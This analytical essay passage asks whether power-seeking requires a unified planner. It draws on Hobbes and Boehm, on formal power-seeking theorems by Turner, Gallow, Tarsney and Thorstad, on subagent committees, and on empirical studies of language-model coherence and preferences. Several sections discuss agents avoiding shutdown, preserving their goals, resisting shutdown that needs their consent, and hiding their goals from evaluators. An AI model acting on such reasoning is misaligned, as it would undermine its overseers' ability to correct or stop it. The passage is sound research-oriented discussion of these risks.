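Other people can also give someone a reason to seek power by being a threat. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to everyone "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He defined a man's power as his present means to get some future good, so this desire isn't necessarily the drive it sounds like. He said that even people who would be content with a moderate amount of power keep seeking more, because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have.

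Hobbes explained this by describing life without a government to keep the peace. Suppose a farmer wants only to live on his own land. He knows that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. He can't easily tell which of his neighbours are like this, and if he waits for an attack, he may be too weak to resist. He therefore has a reason to take a nearby hill first. A peaceful neighbour sees him take it, can't be sure why, and has the same reason to arm himself.

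A few people with a drive for power can make many others seek it as a means to other ends, such as safety. If a farmer has ten neighbours, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being a conqueror, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them is. That might be enough to make him build a wall and hire guards, even though most of his neighbours want to be left alone. The number of people who want power for its own sake would then understate how much power-seeking they cause.

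This is a theoretical argument, and its strength depends on the circumstances. A farmer who trusts the police and the courts has much less reason to seize the hill. But the argument requires very little unity. The farmer doesn't need consistent preferences or a plan for his old age, as long as he continues to value something that others could take. He also doesn't need to fear an attack all the time, because a wall he builds in one anxious month will still be standing after he stops worrying.

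### Keeping would-be rulers in check

Many small societies have managed without the powerful ruler that Hobbes thought people need to end this contest. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) studied societies, including bands of hunters and gatherers, whose members treat one another roughly as equals. He argued that people create this equality deliberately. They disapprove of bossiness and act together to dominate anyone who tries to lead too forcefully. Other anthropologists had mostly explained the equality by the way such people live. A band that moves camp every few weeks can't store much wealth, for instance. Boehm objected that equality appears in a wide variety of natural and social settings.

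Their methods range from criticism and ridicule to disobeying a would-be leader, leaving him behind and occasionally killing him. Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari, described a mild version. When a hunter kills a large animal, the others complain that it is thin. One man explained to Lee that a young hunter who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief, so they belittle his meat to keep him modest. The hunter still has food and friends, but his skill doesn't give him authority over anyone.

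Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. According to an American Scientist review of his later book, such societies still have competition, and the group has to stay vigilant against people who would dominate it. This suggests that at least some people in these bands want to rule, since otherwise there would be little to watch for. We can't tell how many do, because a successful band gives them few chances to show it, and one ambitious man in thirty might be enough to sustain the custom.

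The people who restrain the hunter are seeking power too, in the sense of control over what another person does. They seem to want it mainly for the sake of their own freedom, which fits what Lammers found in modern societies. Because they act together, none of them has to be very persistent, since someone else will probably take over if one loses interest in mocking him.

Boehm's account also suggests two possible explanations for the low rate of power-seeking in ordinary life. A talented man who doesn't try to rule his neighbours may have no wish to, or he may expect them to stop him. Thorstad made a similar point about why so few people try to gain control over humanity. Schwartz and Bardi's surveys can't separate these explanations, because people who grow up being laughed at for boasting may come to regard power as unimportant.

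### A drive, a means or a plan

Researchers can't yet say what share of human power-seeking comes from a drive for power itself, because different motives can lead to the same behavior. A senator who runs for a fifth term may love the work, fear what her rivals would do in her place, enjoy the respect, and dread having a boss again, and her decision to run doesn't show which motive is strongest. The experiments measure how much people value control after most of its benefits have been removed, but outside the laboratory control usually brings those benefits. Someone who pays a small sum in an experiment to decide what a stranger earns may still apply for a manager's job mostly for the money.

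The evidence suggests that most people want control over their own decisions, at least partly for its own sake. Fewer people appear to want control over others for its own sake, and the strength of this desire seems to vary a great deal. People often seem to seek power over others as a means to freedom, safety, money or respect. If these are the usual reasons, agents that aren't unified planners and don't have a human love of power could still have some of them. But the evidence on autonomy suggests that many people would stop seeking power once they were secure and free, far short of ruling everyone.

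Researchers know even less about the role of long plans. Choosing whether to keep the right to make a decision takes a few minutes, and a Little Alchemy player can gain options one step at a time. These findings show that people can seek small amounts of power without looking far ahead, but not that anyone can take over a country this way, because separate attempts to gain a little influence may never add up to a successful coup. None of these studies measured all three relevant things in the same people: how much they valued power, how well they kept to long plans, and how much power they eventually gained. Doing so would mean following ambitious people for decades.

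Leaders who reach the end of a term might provide a partial test of whether people want power for its own sake. A president who will go to prison if he leaves office has a practical reason to stay, so his refusal to go is weak evidence that he loves power. A president who tried to stay when he could retire safely with money, honours and complete freedom would provide better evidence. Even then, he might sincerely believe that his country needed him, in which case he would still want power as a means.

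## How much unity power-seeking requires in theory

Theorists can specify how an imagined agent makes choices and prove what it will tend to do. Because they state their assumptions, readers can check which properties of a unified planner each proof uses. Most of these proofs define power as control over one's own future options, so even a sound proof is far from enough to predict that an agent will take control of others.

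### Agents that always find the best plan

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known results in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves among a finite number of states, such as the positions in a video game. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions so as to earn the most reward over time. A discount rate, γ, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state, and as γ approaches 1 it gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present.

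They define the power an agent has in state s as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) gives the agent no credit for where it already is, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. In effect, the formula measures how well placed an agent would be if it learned its goal only after arriving at s.

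Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and remain in the better one, its power is 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

Turner and colleagues define what agents "tend" to do by taking a reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. An action tends to be optimal if, for any starting reward function, it is better than the alternative in at least as many of these versions as it is worse. Suppose going right leads to a region that contains a copy of everything on the left, plus something extra. Swapping the rewards of the matching states turns each version in which left is better into one in which right is better, so going right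 tends to be optimal.

This holds for any discount rate, but at γ = 0 left and right can be equally likely to be the better choice, because the agent compares only the next state on each side. Extra options attract the agent only if it cares at least a little about what comes later.

The theorem about shutdown assumes a much more patient agent. Turner and colleagues proved it for γ = 1, where the agent ignores temporary rewards and maximises its long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, being killed by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

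These agents have nearly all the unity that critics object to assuming. The reward function gives them a single, fixed ranking, one policy controls all their actions, and that policy is the best available. The long horizon is the only optional part, though the result about shutdown requires it too.

The theorems also cover harmless behaviour. They suggest, for instance, that a robot will tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense will disempower others. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a few goals that benefit greatly can raise it.

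Another model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, deals with resources instead of options. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses it. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise the sum of what it values in each. The agent doesn't mind stripping a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. The model requires a demanding kind of single ranking, because the agent must be able to add up everything it cares about.

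### Agents that can be pointed at something else

Real agents rarely find the best plan. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli therefore replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it to different outcomes.

In their version of Pac-Man, he can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose he assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order. Death gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders, so a Pac-Man who picks his favourite outcome survives in the other four. A Pac-Man who always picks his least favourite also survives in four. If he ignores the values and picks at random, he survives two times in three. All three procedures favour survival because there are two ways to live and one way to die. An agent that chose death whatever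 its goals were would not be retargetable, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

More generally, suppose that every goal that leads an agent to choose from set A can be rearranged into n goals that lead it to choose from set B, and that no two of the original goals share any of these n rearrangements. Then among all the rearrangements of any goal, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

The same reasoning can apply to a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes it finds good enough. Suppose door A leads to one outcome, and door B leads to a room where the agent can choose any of three. If exactly one of the four outcomes is good enough, and each is equally likely to be it, the agent chooses door B three times in four. The same is true if two or three outcomes are good enough, because the agent is still equally likely to pick any of the four.

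But the satisficers Simon described take the first acceptable option they find. Suppose the agent always looks behind door A first. If only one of the four outcomes is good enough, it still chooses B three times in four, but if three are good enough, it chooses A three times in four. So an agent that accepts most outcomes and considers the less powerful option first will usually choose that option.

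A retargetable agent doesn't need to rank outcomes consistently or search for the best means, but it still has to steer toward an outcome. Turner and Tadepalli's random agent is like a driver who goes to a randomly chosen destination, which they point out is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

The difference can determine whether the player survives in Montezuma's Revenge, an old adventure game in which the player has five possible first moves. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If changing a procedure's goal can redirect it only among immediate moves, it will tend to choose one of the other four and die. If changing the goal can redirect it among eventual outcomes, it will tend to climb down, because far more outcomes are open to a living player.

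In Turner and Tadepalli's main example, the agent chooses what will be on the screen after 1,000 steps and then follows a policy that produces that screen. The choice may be random, but the agent needs a single controller and a stable target for those 1,000 steps. This resembles Carlsmith's later account, in which an AI system has to stay consistent only until it finishes its plan.

The agent also has to be capable enough to reach the outcomes in question. DQN, a learning program from 2015, never learned to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its reward could not make it leave. A later program, Go-Explore, explored much better and could probably be redirected to many parts of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable.

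Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the system it produces. A company might be able to use the same process to train systems for a thousand different jobs, even if no finished system could be redirected to another job. To conclude that such systems will seek power, one has to assume that different rewards in training instil different goals, which the systems then pursue. Turner and Tadepalli call this part of their argument speculation.

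### Counting goals and predicting behaviour

Thorstad objects that we can't predict much about how any particular agent will behave by counting rearranged goals. An agent that values being shut down at 3, one room at 2 and a second room at 1 will shut itself down. If shutdown and the second room swapped values, it would go to that room instead, but an agent acts on the values it has.

The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other sets of values. Thorstad gives an example in which he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. The numbers can be assigned to the acts in 24 ways, and helping her comes first in only six. But his preference for helping her isn't just luck, because his upbringing shaped his values. Thinking of more crimes wouldn't make him more likely to commit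 one. Similarly, developers select what they train a system to do.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that they need to argue for this difficulty, and he seems right that the theorems don't supply an argument. Treating every rearrangement as equally likely is at most a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how a system was trained, and evidence about its training should quickly replace it.

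Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last. The shutdown theorem depends on shutdown being a single state, so he suggests replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If each state consists of something harmless, like counting sheep, the same counting argument implies that most agents will choose Dreamland, which would be an easy fix for the danger. Someone might object that a clever agent would see that these states are much alike. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which undermines the original argument about shutdown. Likewise, if the three outcomes behind door B are the same prize in three colours, an agent that doesn't care about colour has no more reason to choose B than A.

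He also argues that the theorems don't establish what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since an agent might avoid shutdown in order to save whales. And he complains that such models make an agent wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. Defenders who think the agent would understand but not care have to argue for that instead of building it into the model.

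### Later selves who want different things

None of these agents is in conflict with itself. Economists have modelled people with inner conflicts, some kinds of which make future options more valuable and others less valuable.

In "A Representation Theorem for 'Preference for Flexibility'" (1979), David Kreps studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, without knowing what they will want by then. Suppose a woman is equally likely to want *a* or *b* tomorrow. Getting the one she wants is worth 1, and getting the other is worth 0. A menu with only *a* is worth 0.5, because half the time she will want *b*. A menu with both is worth 1, so she should be willing to give up anything worth less than 0.5 to keep the second option.

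A perfectly stable planner who knew that she wanted *a* would pay nothing to keep *b* available. The less sure a person is of her future wishes, the more she gains from money, free time and other things that keep her choices open, so instability can give her a reason to seek power over her own future. But the woman in Kreps's example has this reason because she wants to satisfy her future wishes, whatever they turn out to be. If she thought those wishes were foolish, she would have no reason to pay for options that serve them.

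In "Temptation and Self-Control" (2001), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described someone who would pay to have fewer options. They value a menu at

V = max(u + v) − max v,

where u measures how good an item is by the person's own considered judgement and v measures how tempting it is. The first maximum is over what she could choose, and the second is the strongest temptation she faces. Suppose a salad has u = 3 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 1 and v = 1. The salad alone is worth 3 − 0 = 3. With both on the menu, the salad scores 3 and the burger 2, so she chooses the salad, but resisting the burger costs her 1 and the menu is worth only 2. She would give up something to keep the burger off the menu even though she isn't going to eat it.

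If the burger's temptation rose to 3, she would give in. The burger would then score 4, and the menu would be worth 4 − 3 = 1, the same as the burger alone. Unlike the student with her personal rules, she can't change how she sees the choice, so she can protect herself only by avoiding the menu.

Someone who fears giving in to temptation has a reason to avoid some kinds of power. For instance, a politician who fears what he would do with emergency powers may vote against having them. The same person can have reasons to seek some options and avoid others. Someone who doesn't know whether she will want to study law or medicine may want a place to study each, but not want a line of credit at a casino because she fears she would gamble with it. To predict whether inner conflict will make her seek options, we need to know whether she expects to endorse what her later self does with them.

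### Committees with vetoes

An agent's parts can also have different preferences at the same time. Omohundro expected advanced systems to develop a single utility function. "Why Subagents?" (2019), an essay by John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong, describes a kind of agent that has no such function but still avoids losing resources through inconsistent choices. The agent is a committee of subagents, each with consistent preferences, that makes a change only if no member objects.

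Suppose a woman has one subagent that wants money and another that wants free time, and either can veto a change. She will accept a raise with no extra hours. The second subagent will veto a move from a relaxed, badly paid job to a demanding, well-paid one, and the first will veto the reverse. She will keep whichever of these jobs she starts with, so no single ranking of the two explains her behaviour. But no series of offers she accepts can return her to the same job with less money, because each subagent vetoes any change that makes things worse by its own standards.

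Wentworth compared this with financial markets, which can be very hard to exploit even though traders want different things and the market has no single goal. If he was right, an agent can avoid waste without a complete ranking.

Elliott Thornley made a more general objection in "There are no coherence theorems" (2023). Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing something worse than it could have had, although people often cite theorems in support of that claim. The theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for example, assumes that an agent can compare any two options and has a few other properties, and shows that such an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility. It doesn't show that an agent without those properties will lose anything.

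He also described how an agent that can't compare everything could avoid trading its way into a worse position. Suppose a man prefers a holiday with £10 to the same holiday without it, but has no preference between either of these and a new bicycle. He might swap the holiday and the £10 for the bicycle, and then swap the bicycle for the holiday alone, which leaves him £10 worse off. He can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option he has already turned down. After giving up the holiday with £10, he would refuse to swap the bicycle for the holiday alone.

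He can follow the rule without a complete ranking, but he must remember what he turned down and let that memory control his later choices. If a different part of him handled each swap and kept no record, he could still lose the £10. Thornley's argument therefore weakens the case for a single ranking more than the case for a single controller.

Wentworth later doubted his argument. In "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), he and David Lorell argued that committee members often have a reason to give up their vetoes. Suppose a person will receive one of two job offers next year, each equally likely. The first is worth +3 to the subagent that wants money and −1 to the subagent that wants leisure, and the second is the reverse. If both subagents keep their vetoes, one of them will veto whichever offer comes, and neither will gain anything. If they agree now to accept either offer, each expects 0.5 × 3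 + 0.5 × (−1) = +1. A committee that makes enough of these bargains will begin to act as if it were maximising a single weighted sum of its members' aims.

This is a better argument for unity than the threat of a clever bookmaker, because the members gain from unity even if nobody tries to exploit them. But they have to foresee the offers and trust one another to keep the bargain, since one of them will regret it once an offer arrives. In a person, it isn't clear what would stop that part from using its veto anyway. So the pressure towards unity should be stronger in agents whose parts can make binding agreements.

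### When subagents agree to gather resources

Subagents with different goals may agree to seek power because it is useful for many goals, but this depends largely on who will control what they gain. Suppose a project would bring in 10 units of money and require 2 units of effort from each of two subagents. If they expect to share the money equally, each gains 5 − 2 = 3 and both approve. If the first expects the second to spend it all, the first loses 2 and vetoes the project.

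Money is easier to share than political office, since a mayor must either build the road or not. A subagent that wants the road and one that wants a park on the same land may both want to win the election, but only if each expects to get its way often enough afterwards. They could agree that one decides about roads and the other about schools. If whatever one gains the other loses, no project can benefit both, so they will never agree on one.

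Vetoes also make a committee favour whatever happens by default. If someone asks the committee to hand over its money, any member who would lose from the transfer can block it. But if the money will disappear unless the committee acts, any member who objects to the necessary action can prevent the committee from saving it. A committee might therefore gain power slowly but resist giving it up. It might also refuse a shutdown that needs its consent but fail to resist one that happens automatically.

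Instead of using vetoes, a divided agent may add up its motives, as it can in shard theory. If the strongest subagent at any moment takes control, each may grab resources while it can because it doesn't trust the others, much like Hobbes's farmers. We can't infer much from the number of subagents until we know how they reach decisions.

### How much instrumental convergence survives

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that she is perfectly rational and finds only three biases. She will tend to leave less to chance, to preserve her present desires, and to prefer acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources.

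The first bias is easiest to see in one-off choices. For any two acts with different consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When she has three or more options, she is more likely to choose one whose result is nearly certain. An act that could lead to many different results tends to rank in the middle, because the good and bad possibilities average out, while an act with one certain result is more likely to be the best or the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia has about a 38 percent chance of choosing the act that leaves least to chance and a 29 percent chance of choosing the one that leaves most. This bias doesn't clearly favour power. For instance, improving her own mind might make her future less predictable, because she wouldn't know what she would choose afterwards.

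Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should preserve its desires. Gallow argues that in simple cases, changing them can only lead the agent to later choose something it now likes less. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. If they are right, an agent could be entirely rational and still lack the stability of a unified planner.

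The bias towards more choices depends on unity over time. In Gallow's example, Sia can take the prize on offer each day, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. With ten prizes, nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting. If she picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably wait on the first day. Gallow says the case is more complicated if she can't commit to a plan and has to predict what her later selves will do.

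Another of Gallow's examples shows how much Sia can lose by being unable to bind her later self. She wants only paperclips. A machine that never errs has predicted whether she will hand over one paperclip tomorrow, and has already given her 100 if it predicted that she will. Today she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction before she chooses. If she doesn't know it, she will hand over the paperclip, because Gallow assumes she makes whichever choice she would be happiest to learn she had made, and handing it over would be a sign that she has the 100. If she does know it, she will see no point in handing over the paperclip, so the machine will have given her nothing. She therefore gives up the 90, hands over one more tomorrow, and ends up with 9. If she could stick to a plan, she would hand over only the one and keep 99.

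In the doors example, a maximiser with random desires chooses door B three times in four, because she expects to pick her favourite of the three outcomes behind it. If a later self with unrelated desires will do the picking, B leads to a random outcome from her present point of view, and she is as likely to prefer A as B. Extra options attract her only if she trusts the later self who will use them or, like Kreps's woman, wants that self to be satisfied whatever it chooses.

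Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is somewhat more favourable to instrumental convergence. It also assumes random goals and a perfect maximiser that is certain its goals won't change. In a note, Tarsney says he is sceptical of the usual arguments that highly optimised agents must be maximisers.

Tarsney says an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will run some risk to get it.

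Real options are usually harder to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. Another option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one scores 1 with the first option and 5/6 with the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome scores 1/3 with the first and 1/2 with the second. Which option gives more useful power depends on how many outcomes satisfy the agent, so no complete ranking of options by power could predict what random agents will choose, as Tarsney proves.

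The problem largely disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever a maximiser wants, it could not do better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Absolute power would also suit an agent that expects its wishes to change, as long as it wants its later self to be satisfied. But a committee of subagents with vetoes might find absolute power the hardest kind to agree on, because whichever subagent controlled it could permanently overrule the rest.

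Even then, the motives Carlsmith lists could hold an agent back. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state can seek power without destroying its rivals, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. Tarsney thinks we will learn relatively little from convergence if AI systems exist among many others of similar strength, as people do now. An ambitious agent would then face rivals, and might have to give up things it values, such as a quiet life.

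Gaining power does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would defer to any suggestion. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and stopped giving way.

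## How unified AI systems are in practice

An agent with only some of a unified planner's properties could still seek power, so it matters which ones today's AI systems have. Researchers have mostly tested language models, which write text a word or so at a time and can use tools such as a web browser. The tests resemble those that psychologists and economists give to people. Some check whether a model's choices fit a single ranking. Others check whether it behaves the same way when given the same problem again, or measure how long a task it can finish.

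### A different mistake each time

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give several answers to the same question. Hägele and colleagues used this to separate two ways of failing. A model that makes the same mistake every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose mistakes keep changing probably isn't pursuing any goal consistently. They split a model's error into two parts:

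error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. They then defined

incoherence = variance ÷ error,

which is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors are pure scatter.

Suppose a model has to repair a program, and an automatic test scores each attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure. If half its attempts succeed, its average score is 0.5, which is 0.5 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.25. Each score is also 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.25 and the incoherence is 0.5. If the model always fails, bias² is 1, and the variance and incoherence are both 0.

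The study used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from the summer of 2025 that write out intermediate steps before answering. They answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about AI safety. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently on nearly every attempt.

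The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. However, allowing models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling with the question, rather than the cause of its incoherence.

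Averaging ten answers from o4-mini also helped, cutting the variance to about a tenth but leaving the bias unchanged. But an agent can't use averaging on an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose slightly. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently, though this was a toy problem with one simple goal.

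### Almost perfect but almost wholly incoherent

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance accounts for virtually all of the model's error, so it counts as almost wholly incoherent by the paper's measure. Yet it hardly ever errs, and it could carry out a harmful plan far more reliably than a less accurate model. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

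The repair example shows that the problem also arises in less extreme cases. With one pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals the success rate, so if a model improves from succeeding half the time to nine times in ten, its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The relationship is less simple for totals over many questions, but a model can look less coherent because it has become more reliable. This can't easily explain the result about longer attempts, since those were no more accurate, but it makes comparisons between small and large models hard to interpret.

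Varied behaviour can also be the best strategy. A good player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, because a predictable player loses.

One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems.

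A commenter defended the underlying idea, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way, because it can work out what serves that goal and do it every time. On this view, if powerful models' errors are scattered, that is some evidence that confusion will be a bigger problem than wrong goals. The essay's author answered that a system hiding its goals could look friendly and inconsistent for as long as anyone was measuring it.

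The experiments can't settle this dispute because researchers can calculate bias only when they know the right answer, such as the correct option or a program that passes its tests. Hägele and colleagues say this limits what they can conclude about hidden or open-ended goals. A model with a hidden goal of gaining influence might answer chemistry questions just as it would without that goal.

They also worry about a kind of bias that their tasks mostly lacked. For example, if a company rewards a model for closing customer complaints, the model may learn to close them without solving the customers' problems. More training would then make it do this more consistently.

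### Choices that fit a ranking

Other researchers have found a good deal of consistency in models' stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders, fitted a utility for each outcome to the choices, and tested how well these utilities predicted other choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest models also had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice.

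Larger models also tended to value a situation by its likely consequences, as an agent would if it wanted some things as means to others. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, and this preference didn't change with capability. More capable models were more averse to coercive power, with some exceptions. Larger models also tended to dislike outcomes in which their preferences would later be reversed. That fits Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

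A consistent ranking of outcomes didn't guarantee consistency over time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices implied a discount rate that fell as the delay grew. People often discount the future this way, which can lead them to abandon their plans, much as present bias does. But GPT-4o had no use for the money, so it may only have been reproducing how people write about such choices.

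### Do the models mean it?

Later studies have challenged these findings. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on many questions in which it had to pick one of two options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same set of countries with and without a neutral answer. GPT-4o again seemed to value some nationalities more than others when it had to pick one, but it valued them equally when it could answer neutrally. Being forced to choose may therefore produce a consistent pattern of answers even when the model has no preference.

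In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay consistent when the options change slightly. For example, a model that prefers a law protecting an endangered species to a new museum should also prefer a more effective version of that law to the museum. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose a statement as the statement becomes more desirable. Across 16 model versions, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, this held for all seven versions of a statement in only 59.5 percent of cases on average.

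When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. Model size made no clear difference to scores. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3 percent with reasoning, while the full GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 percent. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 tested, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. The gains from reasoning don't conflict with the finding about long attempts, because Hägele and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning allowance usually made errors slightly more consistent.

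This test is so strict that a whole set of seven fails if a model chooses one version 50 percent of the time and the next, better version 48 percent of the time. Most choices did move in the right direction as the statements improved. The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes. Opus 4.6 got the highest score, 80.1 percent, but its choices changed unusually little from one version to the next. Together, the two studies suggest that models rank very different outcomes fairly consistently and similar ones less so. The same was true of some of Tversky's students, who made circular choices between gambles that differed only slightly.

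Models seem to be less consistent when they have to put numbers on preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate figures such as how much a person would pay for an item, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. However, the models were judging someone else's preferences rather than reporting their own.

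It is also unclear how much a model's stated preferences affect its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings of each model's preferences, which predicted 94.4 percent of further choices by seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing about the promises. Entries written for outcomes the model had ranked high beat entries written for outcomes it had ranked low 51.2 percent of the time, which is about chance.

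When the prompt stressed the need for a good performance, entries won 76.8 percent of the time, so the models were able to write better. They might not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the promises entirely, because they wrote worse when the money would go to a harmful cause. A person who says she cares about saving whales but works no harder when it would help them might be insincere or weak-willed. With a model, the simpler explanation may be that answering questions about outcomes and writing essays are separate skills, and nothing in its training connected them.

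*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, which supports Mazeika and colleagues with evidence from choices that had some consequence. The models also chose the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, and this difference was largest in the more capable models. Wang and colleagues point out that training often rewards models for doing dull work, so it doesn't obviously explain the preference. The result suggests that training can produce preferences nobody intended, although a dislike of sorting words isn't a long-term goal.

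### Steady preferences and unsteady work

A model's preferences can become more consistent while its errors remain inconsistent. An amateur chess player may always prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing, yet blunder in a new way every game. She would be coherent by Mazeika and colleagues' measure but incoherent by Hägele and colleagues'. Conversely, a model that always picked the first option listed would make the same mistakes every time it took a fixed exam, but it would have no preferences, since swapping the options would reverse every choice.

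Studies of preferences test whether a system has a single ranking, and studies of errors test how reliably it carries out a task, but neither tests whether its goals last. On the evidence so far, current models resemble divided humans more than the unified planner, because they have a rough ranking that only partly governs what they do. But a woman who wants to be mayor still wants it the next morning, whereas a language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the others, unless its developers or users give it one. An aim it forms in one conversation therefore has no obvious way to reach the next.

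### Staying with a long task

The best-known evidence on how long AI systems can keep working towards a goal comes from METR, a research organisation that tests them. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. After METR updated its estimates in 2026, a forum essay called *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, or doubling in less than four months. In May 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above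 16 hours.

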